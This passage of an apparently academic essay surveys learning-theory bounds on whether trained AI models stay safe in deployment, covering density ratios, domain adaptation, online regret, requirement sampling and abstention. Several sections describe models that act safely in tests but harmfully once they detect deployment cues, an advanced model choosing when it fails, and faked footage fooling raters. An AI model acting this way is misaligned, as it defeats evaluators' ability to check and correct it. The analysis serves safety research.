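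The third assumption already supplies the troublesome pair, so the theorem proves little beyond it. The patched-model construction shows how to obtain such a pair in a rich class. The testing signal isn't essential to the proof, but it makes the third assumption easier to believe, because a model can behave well in every test by responding to one feature that the tests share.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half the deployment layouts. An agent that crosses safely when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut, gets the same test results as one that always crosses safely. He also fine-tuned a small language model to behave differently when the prompt signalled an evaluation. This shows that someone can build such a model, but not that ordinary training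 produces one.

He gives a bound on how far behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the mutual information between the setting (testing or deployment) and what the agent observes, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If the two settings are equally likely, the probability of any action, or set of actions, can differ between them by at most √(2I). When guardrails are the only clue in the lava example, I is about 0.216 (in natural units) and the bound is 0.66. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an I of 0.005. An input that occurs in deployment and never in testing is a clue, so the bound helps only if the tests closely resemble real use.

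Santos-Grueiro says his theorem is not a universal impossibility result. He allows that inductive biases could determine a model's behaviour outside the tests, and a hard bias can do so completely.

### Classes that leave no room for a patch

Suppose a controller receives a requested speed s and an alarm reading a, which is 1 if the alarm is sounding and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis class contains only linear models, which output w₁s + w₂a for some pair of weights. The controller should run at the requested speed, minus 5 when the alarm sounds, so the correct weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −5.

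If the alarm stays silent throughout training, the examples fix w₁ at 1 and leave w₂ free. One zero-loss model speeds the pump up by 5 during an alarm, so the guarantee about every low-loss model fails as before. If the training distribution also includes a request for 8 with the alarm sounding, for which the correct output is 3, then w₂ must be −5. Only one model now has zero loss, and it is right for every speed with or without an alarm, including combinations that never occurred in training. We can't change this model's output at just one unseen input, because the resulting function would no longer be linear.

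In general, a linear model with d weights has this property if the training inputs have full rank, meaning that they include d inputs none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Any two models that fit all d inputs must then have the same weights. A version of the guarantee also survives a small loss. Take the squared error as the loss, and let σ be the smallest average squared value that the training inputs have along any direction. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix.) If the expected loss is at most λ, the model's error on any input x is at most

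‖x‖ × √(λ/σ),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. With λ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, the error is at most a tenth of that length. If the alarm sounds in only one training input in ten thousand, σ is at most 0.0001 and the bound is no smaller than the length of x itself, which is useless for most purposes.

This is an every-model guarantee for inputs that P never generates, so the patched-model argument refutes such guarantees only for classes that contain the patch. But the linear guarantee assumes realizability, which here means that the correct rule is linear. If that is false, the training data may not reveal it.

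Ebtekar and colleagues mention a function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten. Suppose this is the correct rule for the original nineteen-setting pump, so the pump should be off for requests below 10 and run at 10 for all others. The developers use the class of straight lines and train on requests of 11, 14 and 17, for which the correct output is always 10. These requests have full rank for straight lines, so only one line fits them, the constant 10. This line has zero loss and is the only model in the low-loss set, but it is unsafe because it runs the pump at 10 when the user asks for 0.

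The bias therefore lies in the choice of class. A small class can eliminate ambiguity, but it may also exclude the correct rule. Engineers use large neural networks partly because a large class is much less likely to exclude a good model, but it also allows patched ones. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, learning theory can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

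### Whether experience can justify the bias

Someone has to choose the class, or a soft preference within a larger class. The natural justification is that similar choices have worked before. That was the reasoning in the earlier example of a controller that had already learned a hundred other dials.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument applies here too. A dial with nineteen settings has 19^19 possible functions, about 2 × 10^24. If we number these functions, the first hundred dials give us a hundred filled rows in a longer table, and the next dial is an empty row. By the original counting result, the number of ways to fill in the table that make the next dial the identity equals the number that make it any other particular function. They call this result meta-no-free-lunch because it concerns learning how to learn.

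The no-free-lunch argument also applies to evolution. In one thought experiment, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the nineteen settings to themselves, and survives the day only if its function returns that day's input unchanged. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those inputs correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in nineteen gets through a fourth day with a new input. Selection improves the odds on new inputs only if some functions were already more common than others in the starting population.

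A developer reasons in the same way when they say that a training method will produce a safe eleventh model because it produced ten safe ones. The theorem shows that this record supports a guarantee only when combined with the assumption that the eleventh model resembles the others in the relevant respects. That assumption needs its own defence, especially if the eleventh model is much more capable. The theorem doesn't make the record worthless, because it counts all continuations equally and so is open to the same objection as Wolpert's uniform weights.

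Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a similar position by a different argument. Each justification of a hypothesis class relies on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. Tracing these back a few steps leads out of machine learning to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past.

### A preference for accessible programs

Goldblum and colleagues would answer that we should prefer simple explanations. Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what the simplicity is relative to. Simplicity usually means a short description, and the length of a description depends on the language. In some languages, the cubic model has a shorter description than the identity model. And if we prefer simplicity because it has succeeded so far, the meta-level problem returns.

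Their own proposal starts from Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts a sequence of bits by combining the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each additional bit in a program's description halves its weight. The method's loss on each bit is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. If a program has weight w, the method always gives a sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. The method's total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w). For a program with a 100-bit description, that limit is 100 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

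Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of language by replacing simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves something, given the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". In the formal version, the instructions are programs that can read a store of all the information available to the learner.

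They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the store lacks. They also prove that no small program can create such information. In the pump example, an easily written program could settle on the identity function after the first example, but no accessible program would single out the cubic before seeing all three, because it would already have to contain the equivalent of those examples.

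This is a principled reason to prefer the identity model, though several philosophers and computer scientists dispute that Solomonoff induction is the right standard. No computer can carry it out exactly, and the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary, according to Ebtekar and colleagues. Researchers have trained networks to imitate it, using the output of random programs as training data. But those data also don't determine what a network outputs on unseen inputs, so the networks' success on new inputs must depend partly on biases they had before training.

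The theorem is also a different kind of promise from an alignment guarantee. It establishes that no realistic alternative would predict much better, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may still be inaccurate. Its bound covers the total loss over a sequence, with the correct answer revealed after every prediction. Giving the correct answer a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the loss, so an allowance of 100 bits permits ten such mistakes. The bound still holds if one of them occurs on the first request to stop the pump.

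## Limiting the promise to inputs like those seen in training

A patched model does harm only on inputs that are rare or absent in training. If people restrict a system's use so that the deployment distribution Q stays close to the training distribution P, those inputs are also rare in deployment. An every-model guarantee can then hold even for a very large class of models. How close Q must stay to P depends on how rare the harm must be.

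### The density-ratio bound

Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, so that Q(x) ≤ B·P(x) for every input x. Suppose also that every harmful output counts as an error with the full loss of 1. Let harm(h, x) be 1 if model h gives a harmful output on x, and 0 otherwise. Then

R(h) = Σ Q(x)·harm(h, x) ≤ B · Σ P(x)·harm(h, x) ≤ B · L(h).

The limit on the ratio gives the first inequality, and the second holds because the loss counts every harm. Each model with L(h) ≤ λ therefore has a harm rate of at most Bλ. The derivation does not depend on the architecture, the optimizer or the number of models in the class.

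In the pump example, 1% of deployment requests were for 0 but no training requests were, so no finite B was large enough. Suppose instead that one training request in 10,000 is for 0, and that the other three settings keep their relative shares. Then B is 100, and tolerating a harm rate of one in a thousand requires λ to be 10⁻⁵. Each of the eighteen unsafe controllers now has an expected loss of 10⁻⁴, which is too high for the low-loss set, so only the identity model remains.

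If a system has ten million uses a day, an expected loss of 10⁻⁶ and a B of 100, its rate of harm is at most 10⁻⁴, which allows an average of 1,000 harmful outputs a day. If Q were identical to P, the limit would be ten a day. Lowering the limit to one a day with B still at 100 would require an expected loss of 10⁻⁹.

No better bound is possible without further assumptions. For the earlier model that mishandles emergencies, B is 40. Setting λ to that model's loss of 0.0005 gives a bound of 2%, which is exactly the rate of harm the model reaches.

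B is hard to establish for rich inputs such as text, because small differences in word probabilities multiply. If each word of a 1,000-word document is only 1% likelier in deployment than in training, given the words before it, the whole document is about 21,000 times as likely in deployment. A weaker version of the bound allows the ratio to exceed B on a set E of inputs. The rate of harm is then at most Bλ + Q(E). Having the system decline to act on unfamiliar inputs is an attempt to remove the Q(E) term.

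### What clean trials can establish

Developers have to estimate the expected loss from trials. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for any n above 30. The earlier figure of 3,000 training runs for a one-in-a-thousand failure rate comes from the same rule.

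Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure, or 300 days of real use at ten million uses a day. A system that fails once in a billion uses will fail three times on average in those 300 days, so real use is a bad source of evidence if even one failure is unacceptable. Trials drawn from P avoid that danger, but more of them are needed. If B is 100, the failure rate under P must be below 10⁻¹¹, which takes 300 billion trials to establish. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, that number doubles. If a failure occurs and the developers fix it by retraining, they have a new model and must start counting again.

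Developers need far fewer trials if they know which inputs can lead to harm. Suppose that harm is possible only in emergencies, and that one deployment input in a million is an emergency. Then 3,000 trials on simulated emergencies without a failure put an upper bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate in emergencies, and so one in a billion overall. But those trials can't show that harm is impossible outside emergencies, or that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

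### Deployment inputs without the right answers

Developers often have a large record of deployment inputs but don't know the correct output for each. The field of domain adaptation studies what a learner can do with labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. For problems with two possible labels, a well-known bound uses two quantities:

- The discrepancy d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any region on which two models in H disagree.
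- The joint error J is the lowest total of training error and deployment error that a single model in H can achieve.

For every model h in H, the deployment error is at most

training error + d + J.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof. Let h* be the model that achieves J. On deployment inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher under Q than under P, and under P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

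This also gives an every-model guarantee, and it can be informative even when B is infinite, because d ignores differences between P and Q that the models in H can't detect. For example, if the training error is 0.1%, d is 1% and J is 0.2%, the deployment error is at most 1.3%. Reducing the training error to zero lowers the bound only to 1.2%, which is too high to be useful for harms that must be much rarer. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating J requires correct answers for deployment inputs.

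A small d and a small J together are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if either is missing, no learner can guarantee success. This is true even under covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs may change in frequency but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is then a task on which, with probability at least 1/2, the deployment error is at least 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

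Their construction for a small d and a large J places 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, whose correct label is always 0, and deployment uses only the even-numbered ones. The class contains threshold models, which output 1 below some cutoff and 0 at or above it. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so d is about one in a thousand. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point occurs in both distributions. But the even points might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever model it returns, its deployment errors in the two cases add up to 1, so the error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

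A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can greatly reduce or greatly increase deployment errors. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. All the deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold model with the lowest training error has its cutoff at 0.7, so it is wrong on 10% of training inputs and on all deployment inputs. Reweighting moves the cutoff to 1 and removes every deployment error. But if the deployment labels are all 0, ordinary training gets every deployment input right and reweighting gets every one wrong. The theorem's proof makes these two situations indistinguishable to the learner by adding odd and even points to the region above 0.9.

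None of this contradicts the density-ratio bound. In the odd-and-even example, no finite B exists because the two distributions don't overlap. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the missing points a tiny probability wouldn't change the result. B would then be finite but enormous, and the bound would require a correspondingly tiny loss. More training data can't always replace deployment data. *Domain adaptation* (2012) examines assumptions under which it might, and proves that they can be insufficient if the learner has to choose its output from a predefined class. In that case, any learner needs data from the deployment distribution.

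### Retraining on the decisions that arise

If someone can judge the system's decisions after it makes them, those judgments supply the correct answers for inputs that the original training didn't cover. Christiano has proposed studying alignment in a "low-stakes" setting, where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than the time it takes to gather new data and retrain. Developers can then train on the decisions that arise in deployment instead of trying to anticipate the difficult ones. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before much damage accumulates.

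In the formal version, the system makes T decisions in sequence. U[t](y) is the expected utility if it gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. ρ is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs, so it is the most that a single decision can cost. k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision it has made. Christiano's goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times

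ρk√T.

Suppose the worst decision costs $1, the delay is 100 decisions and the system makes 100 million decisions. If the constant is 1, the total shortfall is at most 1 × 100 × 10,000, or $1 million, which is one cent per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the bound falls to a tenth of a cent per decision. But over the first 10,000 decisions the bound is $10,000, which is as much as the system could lose by making the worst decision every time. If the worst decision costs $1 billion instead, the bound for 100 million decisions is 10¹⁵ dollars.

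The proof is easiest when k is 1. U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour after step t, so the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at the individual steps. Online learning, the theory of learners that are trained while in use, calls a sum like this "regret". Suppose the loss is a convex function of the weights, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped, and that a fixed set of weights w* gives the aligned model. Gradient descent with step size η moves the weights from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the current loss. The squared distance to w* then changes by

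−2η g·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖².

Convexity guarantees that the current model's loss exceeds the aligned model's by at most g·(w − w*). So whenever the current model does much worse than the aligned one, the update brings the weights closer to w*. If the starting distance is D, the squared distance can fall by at most D² in total. If no gradient is longer than G, adding up all T steps limits the regret to D²/2η + ηG²T/2. Setting η to D/(G√T) makes this DG√T. G is proportional to ρ, which gives the form Christiano wants. (With a longer delay, k learners could take turns, each handling every k-th decision. Their combined regret would be proportional to ρ√(kT), which is smaller than his target.)

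This bound holds however the inputs change, but it assumes that some model in the class does well on the whole sequence, because regret is measured only against models in that class.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the proof does not apply to it. Christiano offers a heuristic argument instead. If gradient descent fails to find the best weights, this should make aligned and unaligned models alike perform worse, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks the regret argument needs basically the same explanation. He considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this, and said he would change his mind if the evidence contradicted it. His argument for neural networks therefore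 depends on an assumption about inductive bias. Retraining reduces the need to know how a model generalizes to distant inputs, but the aligned model must still be easy for gradient descent to find.

The proof also assumes that someone can measure U, which is often impossible because the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano accepts that the real goal has to be weaker, for example doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. He also warns that low stakes per decision don't make a situation safe, because even if every large change took thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people didn't understand what the AI was doing at each step.

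The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur. If a system's regret is 1,000 errors below the bound, it could get the next 1,000 decisions wrong without exceeding it. Christiano acknowledges this and relies only on the average.

### Testing against a sample of requirements

All the bounds so far use a single loss, which has to capture everything people care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace it with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of inputs and a threshold for acceptable loss. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, assumes a probability distribution over requirements and asks how well a model does on requirements that its developers didn't use in training. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for results like the finite-class bound.)

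They use self-driving cars to explain why a single loss is inadequate. Suppose a developer trains a car to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, drivers vary harmlessly in how far left or right they keep, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting this variation slightly better. Giving a 50% probability to hitting an obstacle adds very little to the average, because such obstacles are rare. The model with the lower loss may therefore be far more dangerous. With separate requirements, performance on wide roads can't compensate for a failure to avoid obstacles, and designers can give the obstacle requirement as much weight as they choose.

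For a given model, let r be its expected loss on a requirement with threshold τ. It scores 0 if r is at or below τ, and (r − τ)² otherwise. The "mis-alignment gap" is the model's average score over the whole population of requirements minus its average score over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the evaluator draws N fresh requirements from the population and also makes N random draws from the training requirements. Each draw comes with m new examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that it is enough to take

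N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and m = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and m is 10, so the evaluator needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Each average score has two sources of error. Having only 3,506 requirements adds at most 0.025, by Hoeffding's inequality. Using ten examples per requirement biases the average upwards by at most 1/(4 × 10), another 0.025. Each average is therefore accurate to within 0.05, and their difference to within 0.1.

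These numbers don't depend on the model's size, because the model is fixed before the evaluator draws the requirements, so there is no need to add up failure probabilities over the whole hypothesis class. Aligned-PAC validation therefore supports only a single-network guarantee. If developers change the model in response to the results, the next evaluation needs fresh requirements or an analysis that accounts for this selection.

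An error of 0.1 still allows large violations, because the scores are squares. A model that exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on every new requirement has an average score of only 0.09. If the requirements permit a collision in 1% of trials, this model could have one in 31%. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator that needs fewer examples because it combines many rough assessments with a few detailed ones. The number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on that growth in general.

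Their pass-or-fail test is easier to interpret. The evaluator accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every sampled requirement. With 60 sampled requirements and 35 examples of each, a model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. The rule of three would give 30 requirements, but the test needs twice as many because 35 examples may expose a violation only half the time. The test may also reject good models by chance, such as one whose true loss is exactly at the threshold.

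They also propose a training method that repeatedly trains models, giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed. It assumes that some model in the class meets nearly every requirement by a margin, and that training finds a good enough model for whatever weights the method assigns. The method produces a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each use. The collection meets every training requirement on average, though an individual model may not. With 100 requirements and an average improvement of 0.1 over the thresholds in each round, their theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Fewer might be enough in practice, but training a large network that many times is infeasible.

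The result covers only the training requirements. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is when success on those requirements extends to new ones. The answer presumably depends on the learner's inductive bias. Their validation results avoid this question by testing the finished model, but they still depend on the distribution of requirements. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements could miss an important harm. An AI could help write the requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

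### Where the restriction breaks down

A bound on the rate of harm is not enough if a single error can't be undone. A system used ten million times a day makes 36.5 billion decisions in ten years. Keeping the chance of even one catastrophic error below 1% requires a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. With a B of 100, verifying that rate by the rule of three takes about 10¹⁵ clean trials. Retraining after the error is too late to prevent the harm. For this reason, UK AISI regards online training as an incomplete answer to changes in the inputs when one dishonest output could be dangerous. It mentions the simple approach of averaging over many outputs, so that no single output takes effect. That might suit a forecast, but it is hard to see how it would work for an irreversible action.

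The errors may also not occur at random. Learning theory normally assumes that the input distribution determines how often failures occur, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might control when it fails. The bound in the earlier example permits 1,000 harmful outputs a day, even if they all fall on the most consequential requests.

Restricting Q is also difficult if the system's own actions affect its later inputs. An agent that writes and runs software creates the files and error messages it reads next. Suppose it takes 100 actions and makes a mistake on one action in a thousand in familiar situations. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. But if its first mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation in which all its later actions may be wrong, the average can be about 5. Since a model's actions affect its inputs, each model has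 its own deployment distribution, and an every-model guarantee needs a B that holds for all of these distributions. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems that their developers had assumed the agents could not affect.

A model may also distinguish testing from use. Suppose every deployment input contains a live account number, but only one test input in a thousand does. A model that does harm whenever it detects a live account has an expected loss of only one in a thousand in testing, but it does harm on every deployment input. The density-ratio bound allows for this, since B is at least 1,000, but developers who haven't noticed the account numbers may believe that B is close to 1. If no test input contains a live account, Santos-Grueiro's argument applies and no number of clean trials will reveal the problem. Fresh requirements in Aligned-PAC won't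 reveal it either if evaluators run all of them in the same artificial environment. Training on real decisions removes this clue, but the model might still detect which decisions people are going to review.

The loss may also fail to count some harms, in which case the step from harm to loss in the density-ratio bound is invalid. In Christiano's story about the faked camera footage, making Q identical to P would not help, and neither would more trials judged by the same raters. A new requirement could catch the fakery only if somebody thought of it and could check what happened without relying on the cameras.

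## Letting the system decline or defer when the data leave the answer open

An every-model guarantee fails when some model that fits the training data gives a harmful answer on an unfamiliar input. But if all the models that fit give the same answer to an input, it doesn't matter which of them training returned. A system could therefore answer only where they agree, and otherwise do nothing or ask a person, which learning theorists call abstention. This approach needs no limit on the deployment distribution Q, so it could cover the unfamiliar inputs that the density-ratio bound does not, but the system might decline nearly everything.

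### Answering only where the fitting models agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyze learners that give each input one of two labels or decline to label it. Their "consistent selective strategy" works as follows:

1. Keep every model in the hypothesis class H that gets all the training examples right.
2. For a new input, find the label that each remaining model gives.
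3. If all the labels are the same, output that label. Otherwise decline.

Under realizability, this strategy never makes an error. The true function is in H and gets every training example right, so it is one of the models that remain after step 1. Whenever those models all agree, they agree with the true function. The proof doesn't depend on probability or on where the input came from, so the result also holds for off-distribution inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker.

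No strategy that is certain to avoid errors can answer more often than one that answers whenever all the remaining models agree. If a strategy answers an input on which two of those models disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them, and that one might be the true function.

The same rule works for the pump, which has nineteen possible outputs instead of two. After the requests 4, 8 and 11, nineteen polynomials remain, and they all give different outputs on each of the other sixteen requests, so the controller declines all sixteen. If a user then asks for 0 and an operator supplies the right answer, only the identity model is left and the controller never declines again.

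### How the class determines what the system can answer

Coverage is the share of inputs from the training distribution P that the system answers. It depends heavily on H.

Suppose the pump must shut down when the pressure reaches an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1. H contains all the threshold models, which output 1 (keep running) below some cutoff and 0 (shut down) at or above it. Let a be the highest training pressure labeled 1, and b the lowest labeled 0. Every model that fits the training data has its cutoff between a and b, so their outputs differ only for pressures in that gap.

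If the n training pressures are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the probability that none lies within a distance s above the true cutoff is (1 − s)ⁿ. Integrating over s shows that the nearest training pressure above the cutoff is at most 1/(n + 1) away on average. The same bound holds below the cutoff, so the gap's average width is at most 2/(n + 1). After 1,000 examples, the system declines on about one new pressure in 500.

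The system can also answer outside the training range. If all the training pressures lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true cutoff is 0.5, the system correctly shuts down at 0.95 and keeps running at 0.05. If the true cutoff is instead 0.8, every training label is 1, and the system declines on any pressure above the highest one in training because the training data don't show where above that pressure the cutoff lies.

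If H contains every function from pressures to labels, the functions that fit the training data disagree on every pressure missing from it, so the system can answer only on inputs it has already seen. A smaller class has the same problem if, for each unseen input, it contains a copy of one of its fitting models with the label changed on that input. A system that can abstain therefore still needs an inductive bias. Its answers are correct as long as H contains the true function, but with a bad choice of H it may decline too often to be useful.

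*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes how the star number of H determines the number of times an error-free strategy must decline. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which H contains one model and, for each input in the set, another model that differs from the first on that input but on no other input in the set. If the star number is s, the best error-free strategy declines at most about s·ln T times on T inputs from the same distribution. Threshold models have a star number of 2, so the strategy declines at most about 28 times on a million pressures. If the star number is infinite, the number of refusals grows in proportion to T for some distributions.

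El-Yaniv and Wiener give a bound for any finite class. After m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs that the system declines is at most

( (ln 2)·min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ) / m,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For 1,000 models, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. An ordinary learner with the same data has an expected error of at most 0.01%. The difference arises because the size of the class now enters directly instead of through a logarithm, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that some classes really are this costly. For a class as large as a neural network's, the smaller number is |X|, so the bound requires roughly as many examples as there are possible inputs.

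Even simple infinite classes can reduce coverage to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and let H contain every straight line that could divide them. For any new point on an arc, some line fits all the training examples but puts that point on the wrong side, so the system declines every new input. Linear models of a numerical output avoided this problem in an earlier example, but a yes-or-no label carries much less information than a number. The result also depends on the arcs, and coverage is provably good if the inputs instead come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

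### Without realizability

If H doesn't contain the true function, agreement among its members is no evidence that they are right. In the earlier example of odd-numbered training points and even-numbered deployment points, the training labels were all 0. Every threshold model that fits them outputs 0 on all points above the lowest training point. If the even points are all labeled 1, the system gets almost every deployment input wrong and almost never declines.

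Noisy labels are also a problem, because step 1 may discard the true function for disagreeing with a mislabelled example. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) therefore sets a weaker goal, that the system should do as well as the best model in H on the inputs it answers. The paper shows that this is possible under a technical condition on the noise, with a refusal rate that shrinks as data accumulate. But the method requires finding the model with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard.

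Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset, so practical systems usually decline when a confidence score is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between these systems and an ideal one to four causes. Some inputs are inherently ambiguous, the model may be too limited, and a finite validation set gives only a rough confidence cutoff. The cause most relevant to safety is bad ranking, where some wrong answers get higher confidence scores than correct ones. Another approach is to train several networks and decline when they disagree, but the networks come from similar training runs and may share a bias that leads them to make the same mistakes.

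### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The small gap for threshold models keeps refusals rare only if inputs come from P. An adversary can keep asking about pressures inside the gap, however narrow it becomes, and the system will keep declining.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, look for classes in which the number of refusals stays limited even when an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an output within ε of the correct one or replies "I don't know" and then observes the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a limit set in advance. The accuracy requirement assumes realizability.

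For a finite class H without noise, the learner says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, because each time eliminates at least one model. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar's regular customers. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from who is present whether there will be a fight. With 20 customers there are over a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. A learner that memorized each group separately might say it a million times.

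The limit can be far higher than the number of answers the controller needs. For the pump's 130,321 polynomials, the limit is 130,320, although four correct answers always identify the right polynomial. Two answers are enough if the class contains only straight lines, but the controller may need all nineteen if the class contains every function.

A learner that refuses to guess sometimes has to decline an enormous number of cases. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions from a list of n all hold, and the learner has to discover which ones matter. A learner that answers "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes. One that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" replies, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 conditions. The first learner's mistakes are all false alarms, so guessing is better if false alarms do no harm. *Trading off Mistakes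 and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies intermediate cases, in which allowing a few mistakes avoids many refusals.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) also allows some errors, but it gives the learner a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs before the learner decides which to answer. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples from P. It then searches H for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment batch. If it finds one, the system declines all inputs on which the two disagree, and the search continues on the rest. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

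When the search ends, h is wrong on at most ε of the batch. The true function agrees with h on the training examples, so it was a possible rival throughout. If h were wrong on more than ε of the batch, the search would have continued.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a bound for new inputs. Let d be the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way, and let

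ε* = √( 8d·ln(2n)/n ) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

With n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε* of new inputs from Q and declines at most a fraction ε* of new inputs from P. For d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4%. Lowering the error limit to 0.1% requires about 7.5 billion examples of each kind. Provably, no learner can improve much on this rate in general.

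The bound doesn't directly limit how often the system declines inputs from Q, and it shouldn't, because the right response to a wholly unfamiliar Q may be to decline everything. If no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training, the system declines at most a fraction Bε* of deployment inputs. In a handwriting experiment, the training set contained only lower-case letters and the test set also included capitals. A simple variant of the algorithm stayed accurate, and most of the inputs it declined were capitals.

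All this assumes that the true function is in H and stays the same in deployment. If the best model in H instead has an error rate of η in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below about √η. So even if the best model errs on only one input in 10,000, the learner may err or refuse on about one in 100.

### An imitator that asks for help

Online retraining corrects an agent only after a bad action has led it into unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to prevent the bad action by having the agent ask for help first.

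The agent imitates a demonstrator, for example a skilled employee. It starts with a countable class of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, and it updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the models by their current weight. It counts a model as a top model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

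Suppose two top models remain. One assigns a 70% probability to replying to an email and 30% to waiting, and the other assigns 50% to each. The agent replies with probability 50%, waits with probability 30%, and asks with the remaining 20%. If either model assigns zero probability to deleting the email, the agent never deletes it on its own initiative.

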